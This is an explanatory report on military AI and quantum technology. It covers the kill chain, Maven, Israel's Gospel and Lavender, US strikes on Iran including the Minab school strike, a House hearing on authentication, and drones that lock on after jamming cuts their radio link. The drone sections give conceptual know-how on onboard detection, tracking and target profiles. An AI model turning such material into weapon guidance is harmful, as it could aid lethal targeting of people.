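# AI and Quantum Technology in Defence: Human Control, Reliability and the Limits of Acting Early

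## How armed forces get from detection to force, and where AI and quantum devices enter

Artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology are separate fields that defence ministries increasingly fund and discuss together. Military AI is software that does work that used to need a person, such as picking out a vehicle in a photograph or drafting a plan. Quantum technology covers devices that use the behaviour of single atoms, electrons and particles of light to measure, calculate or communicate. AI is already in daily use at war. Ukraine's forces use it to fly drones at targets, to help plan operations and to analyse data on Russian missile attacks, Hunder reports for Reuters in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. Most military uses of quantum devices are still being tested or have only been proposed.

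AI and quantum devices both affect how quickly, and on what evidence, an armed force moves from detecting something to using force against it. Soldiers call that sequence the kill chain. The usual names for its steps go back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that his service would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the remark became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

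### One drone, six steps

Suppose a Shahed-type drone, a propeller-driven aircraft that carries explosives and destroys itself on its target, is flying at night towards a power station.

To *find* a drone, the defenders need a sensor that registers it and a judgement that the signal is worth following up. They rely mainly on radar, with cameras and microphones helping at short range. *Defensive Counter-Air Operations* (Schmidt and Pronk, 2021) explains that modern radar software searches hardest where a target is most likely to be and predicts the path of whatever it picks up, which requires knowledge of how particular aircraft fly. A drone that flies in an unfamiliar way makes those predictions less accurate until engineers supply better data. A small short-range drone may also take off well inside the radar's coverage, in which case the defenders needed to find it while it was still on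 the ground.

The next step, the *fix*, establishes exactly where the object is and what it is. The US Department of Defense's doctrine for joint targeting (2018) lists the products of this step as a positive identification, a location precise enough for a weapon, and an estimate of how long the target will stay vulnerable. The crew has to judge whether the blip is a drone or a bird and, if it is a drone, whose. This is hard enough that RUSI's *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed UAS* (2024), a British study, treats detection, classification and discrimination as separate problems. AI helps make these distinctions. In Inside Unmanned Systems' trade article *C-UAS*, an analyst at DroneShield places AI classification at the core of the decision process. DroneShield sells counter-drone equipment, which is a reason to discount the remark a little.

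*Tracking* the drone means following its movement and deciding how urgent a threat it is. Crews compare its course with those of everything else in the air, rank the threats and assign each one to a weapon. Software can predict the drone's path and calculate where an interceptor should meet it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *JATEC and NATO Allied Command Transformation test new solutions* describes a trial in France in which a radar followed a dummy target and an interceptor drone then flew a path that AI-powered software had helped to set in advance. The trial was part of a project against glide bombs, but the division of labour is the same. If crews lose the track, they have to fix the drone's position again, and perhaps find it again, while it keeps flying.

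The step confusingly named *target* includes the decision to use force. Staff check that the object meets the commander's criteria, that the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may fire) permit the attack, and that the object is not on a no-strike list. They estimate collateral damage, which is lower if wreckage falls in a field than on the flats beside the power station. They choose a weapon and clear friendly aircraft out of the way, and someone with the authority to do so approves the attack. The US Department of Defense concedes that this can take a long time. Software can shorten it by matching weapons to threats and drafting the options.

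To *engage* is to carry out the order while watching for changes in the situation. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* (June 2026) describes an interceptor drone that Ukrainian forces have tried in combat in the Kharkiv region. The operator selects a Shahed drone and gives the command. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed, identifies it, follows it and attacks it without further help. The ministry says 95% of the cycle is automated but doesn't explain how it counted. The figure is less informative than it looks, because the remaining 5% includes choosing the target and ordering the attack. The Public's *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat ‘Shaheds’*, citing the New York Times, describes a demonstration in which the operator had more to do. The operator flew the first leg by hand, waited for the software to mark the target on the screen,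 switched on automatic tracking and made the final decision. By the manufacturer's count, AI had played a part in dozens of interceptions since the previous November, out of thousands of operations.

Defenders have options other than colliding with an uncrewed aircraft. Schmidt and Pronk point out that the aircraft may also depend on a control station, an operator and a radio link, and that attacking any of these requires its own kill chain.

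Last, the crew has to *assess* whether the drone came down, whether it needs a second shot, and whether the power station's staff should take cover. Software can compare images from before and after, but US forces generally do not recommend another attack based on a first look alone unless it confirms a miss.

According to the US Department of Defense, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing a target mostly require sensors and analysts, while targeting and engaging it mostly require people and decisions. AI used only in the sensor steps can still affect those decisions. US doctrine already allows a much shorter process of coordination and approval when a single aircraft can both detect and attack a target, and faster detection by software also tends to shorten that process.

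### Classifiers, language models and agents

Much military automation involves no learning. *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024) uses a distinction from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, between systems that follow rules written by experts and systems that learn from examples. In the older, rule-based kind, experts might specify that an alarm sounds when an object is above a set speed and below a set altitude. Missile guidance and autopilots rely on such rules, which adapt badly to unforeseen situations. In machine learning, developers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit them. The trained model follows rules that nobody wrote and that people often cannot work out by inspecting it.

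An image classifier is a machine-learning model that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. For one frame from a thermal camera, it might return 0.93 for "Shahed-type drone", 0.05 for "light aircraft" and 0.02 for "bird". Other software then compares the top score with a threshold that someone has chosen. With a lower threshold, the defenders miss fewer drones but shoot at more birds. In a common design, the scores must add up to one, so even an object that belongs in none of the categories gets a label.

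Performance therefore depends heavily on the training examples. The maker of the interceptor in the demonstration says it trained the system on more than 10,000 recordings of real interceptions. Unmanned Airspace reports that Ukraine's defence ministry gives developers battlefield datasets that include Shaheds, reconnaissance drones and other equipment.

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict each fragment from the ones before it, then train it further to follow instructions. It can summarise a night's radar logs or draft a plan for moving the guns. It does this by producing a likely continuation of the text so far, which does not guarantee that what it writes is true.

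An AI agent is a language model with tools and a program that calls the model repeatedly. The model outputs an action, such as a database query, and the program carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the task is finished. An agent could check missile stocks, find one battery running low, draft a transfer and, if its permissions allow, send the order. For military purposes, those permissions matter at least as much as the quality of the model. The US company Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions alongside human staff. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, finds it unclear where such systems would fall under the Pentagon's rules on autonomy.

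### Quantum sensing, computing and communication

The only quantum devices with a part in the interception just described are the atomic clocks on navigation satellites. Those now in development would play supporting roles. They might give an aircraft its position after jamming has blocked its satellite signals, speed up certain planning calculations, or protect or break the codes on the links between sensors and commanders.

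An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both in which the weights determine the probability of measuring 0 or 1. Measurement yields a single answer and destroys the superposition, so a quantum computer can't simply try every possibility and output the best one. Programmers have to arrange the steps so that the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up, and they know how to do this only for certain problems. Qubits can also be entangled, which means that their measurement results are linked, at any distance, in a way that separate descriptions of the qubits can't reproduce.

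The main practical obstacle to quantum computing is noise. Heat and stray electromagnetic fields disturb quantum states and degrade the information in them, which is called decoherence. *Entangled Frontiers* (Wenting He, 2026), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, gives error rates of roughly 0.1–1% for operations on two qubits in the most advanced superconducting processors. Useful work in chemistry or materials science would probably need a rate of about 0.0001%. If errors are independent, a calculation of 1,000 such operations would finish without an error about 37% of the time at a rate of 0.1%, about once in 23,000 attempts at 1%, and 99.9% of the time at 0.0001%. Engineers hope to close the gap with error correction, which combines many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit.

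The same sensitivity is useful in a quantum sensor, which registers tiny changes in magnetic fields, gravity, motion or time. Sensing is the most mature of the three families and is already in use. Wenting He reports that magnetic navigation systems are beginning to reach the market, though that assessment rests on input from a vice-president of SandboxAQ, a company in the business. Working quantum computers exist, but practical large-scale ones do not yet. The main technique in quantum communication lets two parties share an encryption key and, in theory, notice any eavesdropper. Signal loss over long distances is still a problem, and large networks are still in the future. Defence ministries fund work on all three.

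### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

The same image classifier can be part of a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or plans, and a person decides. The best-known example is Maven, the US military's targeting software. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention, as Outlook India reported in October 2026. The Pentagon's definition is similar. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the revised Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, which classifies a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even when an operator is watching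 and can override it.

By that test the Ukrainian interceptor is not an autonomous weapon, because the operator picks the Shahed. The ministry's headline nevertheless described it as working "autonomously". Under the Pentagon's scheme it is semi-autonomous, a category for weapons that engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. But if two aircraft are flying close together and the interceptor's camera settles on the wrong one, the weapon will attack something the operator did not select.

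Many writers speak of a loop instead. In Madhavan and Sahu's definitions, a human *in the loop* takes every final decision, though software may recommend one. A human *on the loop* supervises the system as it acts and can step in. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts on criteria set beforehand and nobody oversees it. These labels are useful, but states have not agreed on them as legal categories. They describe where a person sits in the process, but not what that person knows, how much time there is, or whether refusing is a real option. A crew on the loop that sets a gun to fire only at fast objects coming in from the sea, for the ten minutes of a raid, may well have more control over events than an officer in the loop who approves a recommendation every twenty seconds.

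The same machine can also be given different labels. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts the operator in the loop. Different orders could presumably put the operator back on the loop. The same article describes a hypothetical swarm on its way to attack a particular formation of tanks that aircraft had spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt them individually, a person has selected the target group, but no person has judged the specific tank about to be hit.

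No American rule requires a "human in the loop", though officials often cite one. Horowitz (2025), who once had charge of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, makes this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had noted before the directive's 2023 revision that the phrase never appears in it. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that US diplomats defended in 2016 as deliberately flexible. The main alternative, meaningful human control, requires that people understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force, but it is no better settled. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

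### Three grades of proactive response

The kill chain described so far begins with a drone in the air, but commanders would like to begin sooner. A proactive response is triggered by a forecast or an advance authorisation, rather than by a human judgement about an observed attack. It comes in three grades, and the consequences of a mistake become much more serious with each one.

The mildest form of acting early is preparation, such as moving air-defence crews towards tonight's likely attack route or patching software before anyone exploits the flaw. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes a model that Talia Beech, a technical adviser there, first built to study where endangered birds gather and in what numbers. It now analyses the movements of Russian forces, and engineers are integrating it into DELTA, a command system with more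 than 200,000 Ukrainian users. NATO gives no figures for its accuracy. Outlook India reports that in October 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry announced further tools for predicting drone attacks, which it had developed with a NATO centre. Nobody fires a weapon because of a wrong forecast at this stage, but it wastes fuel and crews' sleep and may leave another town thinly defended.

The middle grade is automatic response under prior authorisation, which ships have used for decades. A missile skimming the waves may leave the crew only seconds to react, so Phalanx, the radar-directed gun on many warships, has an automatic mode that can fire at incoming missiles without an order for each engagement. Before its 2023 revision, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending crewed platforms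 and installations against attacks that were time-critical or numerous enough to overwhelm the defences. Breaking Defense reports that under the 2023 version, systems protecting uncrewed vehicles are also exempt from senior review, provided they target equipment and not personnel.

Prior authorisation moves the judgement in the "target" step to a point before the "find" step. A commander decides in advance about a class of objects, and sensors and software determine whether an approaching object belongs to it. Even when people do the firing, US targeting doctrine recommends doing as much coordination and decision-making as possible beforehand for fleeting targets. Schmidt and Pronk similarly insist that the right to engage be delegated to air defenders in advance. The arrangement suits a warship because very little apart from a missile comes at it just above the water at 300 metres a second.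 It suits defence against a drone over a city much less well, because the drone flies at the speed of a light aircraft and could be confused with one.

Pre-emption is the most serious way of acting early. It means using force because one believes that the other side is about to attack. Hitting a drone crew before it launches is ordinary combat in a war already under way, but between states still at peace it starts the war. The strike also makes the forecast impossible to test, because once the launch site is destroyed, nobody can find out whether the drones would have flown.

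## How AI software produces target lists and plans

A bombing campaign starts from a list of places to attack, which intelligence staff begin compiling long before a war and keep adding to during it. Software now helps them find targets, rank them and draft a plan for striking each one. The main American example of such a decision-support system is the Maven Smart System.

### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

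In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, set up a team called Project Maven. American drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and the team's first task was to train software to pick out objects in footage from the war against Islamic State. Google supplied some of the early software, but announced in 2018, after staff protests, that it would not renew its contract. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, is now the main supplier. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Palantir built the Maven Smart System on top of Gotham, a platform that police forces and private companies have also used.

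In May 2025 the head of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the Maven programme, said Maven had more than 20,000 active users. NATO had bought its own version that spring. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas (2026) describes a Palantir video from March 2026 in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the whole department now had Maven. He said it had replaced eight or nine separate systems, and that people had moved detections between them by hand. Hudson writes in an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus that the Pentagon has since given Maven long-term status to secure its funding and extend its use.

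### From raw data to a damage report

Suppose planners want to find a truck-mounted missile launcher parked beside a warehouse on the edge of a town.

Maven's data comes from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and written intelligence reports, and each item should come with a place, a time and a source. Much can go wrong before any AI runs. A truck photographed on Monday may have left on Tuesday, or it may be an inflatable decoy. If an analyst's observation is in a database that isn't connected to the system, the planner will never see it.

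A detection model then searches the images. It works much like an image classifier but also locates objects, so it outputs boxes on the picture, each with a label and a score. Published accuracy figures for Maven are few and old. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, which Bloomberg published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Developers have had time to improve the software since then. The percentages also don't separate launchers that the software missed from ordinary lorries that it mistook for launchers. Mistaking lorries for launchers matters most to the people living near the warehouse.

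Even a much better detector would produce many false alarms, because launchers are rare. If the images show 10,000 trucks, including 20 launchers, and the model marks 90% of the launchers and 1% of the other trucks, it will mark 18 launchers and about 100 ordinary trucks. Roughly 85% of its detections will be wrong.

Fusion is supposed to filter out false detections. The software looks for other reports that match a detection in place, time and type, and joins them into one record. The record for the truck might gain a military radio signal from 200 metres away and an informant's account of soldiers at the warehouse. If the signal came from a passing patrol, the record looks convincing but combines two unrelated things. Two agencies may also have each written a report based on the same informant, so the record appears to have two independent sources. Old labels easily survive fusion too.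 Once someone has entered the warehouse as a military store, the software tends to link each new report from that spot to a military store.

The system next ranks the candidates. It might multiply three scores between 0 and 1: the target's importance to the commander's plan, the confidence in its identification, and the chance that it will still be there. A headquarters with scores of 1, 0.5 and 1 would get 0.5 and rank above a minor depot with scores of 0.4, 1 and 1, even though staff are certain of the depot's identification and only 50% confident of the headquarters'. A high rank therefore does not mean that the identification is certain. The criteria may also be wrong. In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, two academic critics of AI-assisted targeting raise bias as a problem, and the article recalls that US forces have previously used "military age male" as a criterion.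 Software would apply that criterion quickly and consistently without correcting it.

For each target near the top of the list, the software proposes a weapon. It compares range, explosive power and the aircraft or launchers available, and estimates the harm to nearby people and buildings. This estimate cannot be more accurate than the database record it relies on. If the database lists a warehouse as an empty military store when two families live upstairs, the casualty estimate will be wrong even if the software models the blast perfectly.

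Maven moves a potential target into what Stanley called a workflow, and Semafor reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, in minutes instead of hours or days. An officer then has to approve the strike, but mostly sees the record that the earlier steps produced. An officer who reads the record carefully can catch a contradiction in it, but not a fact it omits. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite reasons for doubt, makes even contradictions easier to miss.

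After the strike, software compares images from before and after to assess whether the building was destroyed. A hole in the roof shows that the weapon hit the warehouse, but not that the warehouse held military supplies. If staff log the result as a target destroyed, any mistaken identification is recorded as a success, and developers who later train a model on those records will train it to repeat the mistake.

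### What a language model adds

According to Semafor, Maven also takes in data from large language models such as Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. Lyngaas reports, citing several people familiar with US operations, that Claude and similar tools went through data from satellites, intercepted signals and other sources to flag potential targets in Iran. Anthropic and the Pentagon have since gone to court over the limits the company wanted to set on such uses.

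A language model lets a planner type a question in plain English, such as which military sites near a port have shown activity this month, without having to know which database to open and which filters to set. In a common design, a search program retrieves the reports that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. The model can then condense forty reports into a page, or draft several ways of attacking the sites, with aircraft, weapons and timings for each.

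The obvious danger is that the model invents something. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, a commentary, describes a hypothetical but plausible case in which an officer takes seconds to approve a recommendation based on a partly invented intelligence assessment. An omission would be harder to notice. A source report might describe a building as "possibly used for storage until 2015, not checked since", and a summary might call it a storage site. The summary invents nothing, but it leaves out that the use was uncertain and the information old. Drafted plans have a related weakness, because three options can look like a real choice even when all of them assume that the building is military.

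### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that such systems were used in war before Iran. The best-known earlier case is Israel's campaign in Gaza. Most public information about the systems used there comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call.

The first, in November 2023, described a system called Habsora, or the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures for attack. The Israeli military had acknowledged the system on its own website, where it wrote that it used the Gospel to produce targets quickly and that an analyst compared each recommendation with his or her own identification.

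Abraham's second investigation, in April 2024, is much more contentious. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a system called Lavender that produced lists of people. By their account, developers trained it on information about known militants, and it then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group. Early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90% of the time, and the army then allowed officers to rely on its lists. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. The officers also said that the army had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant,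 a number set by people rather than by the software.

The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published in full. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition.

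The military's denial and the officers' account are closer on the software than they first appear, since a database that combines intelligence on suspected militants could well produce scores. They differ over how people used the output, but both could be accurate, because the military describes the rules analysts were supposed to follow and the officers describe what they say happened in practice. Six anonymous accounts can't establish how an entire army behaved, and the military has not released the logs that would show how long analysts spent on each name and how many names they rejected.

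### Operation Epic Fury

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* repeats that claim and adds its own, without evidence, that AI-assisted systems helped to achieve the pace.

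The number's meaning has changed as people have repeated it. A Just Security article on civilian protection says the United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets that day, ten times as many as staff could process before Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000. Suggesting, selecting and striking 1,000 targets are three different claims. Planners usually choose most of the first day's targets before a war begins, so the number of strikes on 28 February is weak evidence of how fast any software was finding new ones.

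Officials have confirmed less than this. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and that the tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days. He did not name them. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials did name Maven, and said that it identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. Cooper and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, both insisted that people made the final decisions. Reports of Claude's part in the campaign come from unnamed sources.

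Hudson goes further and writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target, or merely that somebody looked at its map. Nobody has published the figures needed to judge how much the AI contributed: how many targets the software proposed first, how many of those staff rejected, and how long they spent on each.

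### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the campaign, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and the pharmacy next door. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, reports that at least 157 people were killed, including 123 children, none older than 13. Iranian officials first reported 168 deaths and later lowered the figure to 156.

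The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once been inside the base. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

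The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. People briefed on the inquiry said officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) and Reuters (2026) reported much the same from their own sources.

Later reporting helps explain how a record could stay wrong for a decade. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. The database therefore still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, gives the same explanation. Officials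 also had a second chance to catch the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly issued warnings that old intelligence needed rechecking, and that officials had bypassed them for "expediency".

Reports disagree about AI's part in the strike. Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI, and the article points out that reviewers without older photographs for comparison had little reason to doubt that the area was military. In October 2026, however, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. "Over-reliance"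 might mean that staff trusted a ranking, or that they skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it. Either would be a failing of the people using the system. The New Indian Express notes that no available reporting establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school, and the outdated record would have been just as dangerous in a paper file.

The full report could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has not released it. According to Egypt Independent, a general from outside Central Command conducted the review, and lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April that Central Command has held since. Bloomberg's sources expect nothing to be released before the November elections. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. Draft defence bills in the House and Senate would require the Pentagon to hand over the report.

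### The Washington hearing on authentication

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Much of it concerned authentication, meaning confirming that a target is correctly described in its record. The commission opened with a story from Kirkuk, Iraq. In 2004 an American squad leader there, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold their fire, and the men turned out to be celebrating their brother's wedding.

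Ellison had a few seconds and a clear view, but Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, doubted that someone supervising several AI systems has anything comparable. She said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or means to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, was more concerned with how a system fails than with how autonomous it is. He explained that a small change in the input to a statistical model can produce a very different output, and that investigators may be unable to determine afterwards why it made a given recommendation.

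Several witnesses asked who would notice a mistake. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in May that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and the funding for its data platform, and that its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties state whether AI had played any part in an incident, which the law does not currently require. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, asked whether anybody was checking the accuracy of the thousands of strikes in Iran.

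The official notice of the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, all from advocacy groups, research institutes or universities. The Pentagon sent nobody to dispute their testimony, which consisted mostly of warnings and proposals, with little new evidence about how Maven performs. *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reports that a week after the hearing, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials with a similar worry, that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

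### The case for targeting software

Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can process far more data than people can. This speed has humanitarian value only if analysts use the time saved to check targets. If software assembles a target's file in ten minutes instead of four hours, the analyst can use the remaining time to look for recent photographs, search the internet for the address, and ask a colleague to argue against the strike. At Minab, the internet search alone would probably have been enough to catch the error.

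The commander decides whether analysts get that morning, because the saved time can be used for more checks on each target or for more targets. The tenfold increase that Just Security reports, if accurate, suggests that the United States used the time in Iran for more targets. If so, that was its choice about how to fight, and another commander with the same software could choose differently.

Software can also do checks that people skip because they are dull. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can help to verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Each night, a program could compare old and new photographs of every site on a target list and flag any where a wall, a separate entrance or a playground had appeared, as all three had at Minab. Officials reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had, so the program would need to be hard to ignore. It would be safer if the software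 blocked a target from going for approval unless somebody had confirmed it within, say, the past six months.

Human analysts are also a weak benchmark. On the 2024 figures, they were wrong 16% of the time and Maven 40%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same object only 6% of the time, so requiring them to agree before any strike would prevent many mistakes. The real gain would be smaller, because fog and camouflage cause errors in both people and software. In the Air Force Times article, which draws on Ukrainian drone companies, one interviewee says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of all targets because of camouflage.

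Better records may be the strongest argument for using this software. A digital system can log who opened a file, what it contained at that moment, how long the person looked at it and what the model had recommended. Investigators could then establish in days what has taken months at Minab. But somebody has to decide to keep such a log. Tech Policy Press writes that the Pentagon, when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Until the Pentagon can tell which strikes used AI, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without it, and the claim that the software protects civilians remains untested.

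## Drones that select targets after losing their radio link

An officer who doubts a Maven record can delay the strike until somebody checks it. A drone pilot can look at the screen and steer the drone away, but only while the radio link works. Jammers cut that link most easily close to the target, so drone makers have added onboard software that can finish the attack without the pilot. Some of this software only follows an object the pilot has picked, and some picks the object itself.

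### Why jamming leads to onboard guidance

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) begins with a Ukrainian pilot, Lipa, who set out to attack a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses near the border village of Borysivka. Another pilot had tried twice with standard quadcopters, which are vulnerable to jamming.

A standard attack drone needs two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands out and one carrying video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. In open air, received power falls with the square of distance. If the pilot and the jammer transmit with equal power and similar antennas, the noise reaching the drone is stronger than the commands by a factor of

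(distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)².

When the pilot is 8 km from the drone and the jammer is 2 km from it, the noise is 16 times as strong as the pilot's signal. At 10 km and 100 metres, it is 10,000 times as strong. Radios can tolerate some noise by switching frequencies, but the noise keeps growing relative to the signal as the drone closes in. A diving drone may also drop behind trees or houses that block the signal. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last few hundred metres, where aiming matters most.

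Some drones avoid radio jamming by using a thin optical fibre, which they unwind behind them, instead of a radio link. The fibre is heavy, though, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Cheap but dangerous* (2026) explains that it cuts the payload and range of the Molniya, a Russian plywood attack drone, so Russian units use it selectively. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Russian and Ukrainian armies struggled to make machine-learning drones work at the front in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre instead. Russia's Lancet-3, for example, reportedly had glitches when locking on by itself.

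Onboard guidance has since become common on both sides. In *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*, Kohanets reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, saw automatic lock-on in intercepted footage from Molniya drones.

### How lock-on works, and where autonomy begins

The equipment is cheap. The drone needs a camera, its usual flight controls and a small processor, often a Jetson Orin, which the US company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars for use in robots and computer vision. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that the version in one Russian drone, the MS001, can perform 67 trillion operations per second. A compact detection model needs roughly ten billion operations per image, so such a chip has far more capacity than it needs to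 examine every frame of a video.

These drones rely mainly on two programs, a detector and a tracker. The detector boxes and labels objects in the picture, as Maven's does in satellite images. The tracker takes one box and searches the next frame for the same pattern of pixels, near where the object should have moved. It then passes the object's distance from the aiming point to the flight controls, which turn the drone to reduce that distance. The tracker works without identifying the object, so it can follow a truck, a shadow or a patch of road, and it sometimes switches from one to another.

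WhoWhatWhy describes a test near Kyiv by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes such guidance. An old Lada covered in metal netting drove up and down a road. The drone's operator locked on to it, a marker on the screen turned from green to red, and the drone took over. One employee suggested trying from 200 metres, which at 20 metres a second would put the software in control for ten seconds.

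In the test, a person chose the Lada, and the software only tracked and engaged it. A drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon under either the Red Cross's or the Pentagon's definition, even if its radio fails a moment after lock-on. Outlook India says more generally that resisting jamming does not by itself make a drone autonomous.

Suppose the pilot draws a box on a map and the drone attacks the first truck it finds inside. She has approved a category and an area, but the weapon is now autonomous because its software selects which truck to hit, and she may never see that truck. Her instructions form a target profile, the set of characteristics that the sensor data must match. For a drone with a camera, the profile might consist of a class of object, a minimum score, a boundary and a time limit.

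A target profile can also rank several classes by priority, such as trucks, fuel tanks and people. The software then selects the kind of target as well as the individual object, so the pilot can't know before launch whether the drone will hit a machine or a person.

A single setting may determine whether a drone attacks only the target its operator locked onto or can select another. If smoke hides a truck the operator picked and the tracker loses it, the designers could have the drone climb away, crash in a field, or search for the nearest thing that looks like a truck. If it searches, it may attack a truck that nobody picked. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents human control, and that British officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose.

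### How much guidance improves the hit rate

The published hit rates come from people close to the war effort. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence technology programme, told Reuters that most units flying drones by video hit their targets 30–50% of the time, and that the rate for new pilots was as low as 10%. He predicted that AI would raise the rate to about 80%. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the research institute CSIS, wrote that autonomous guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two.

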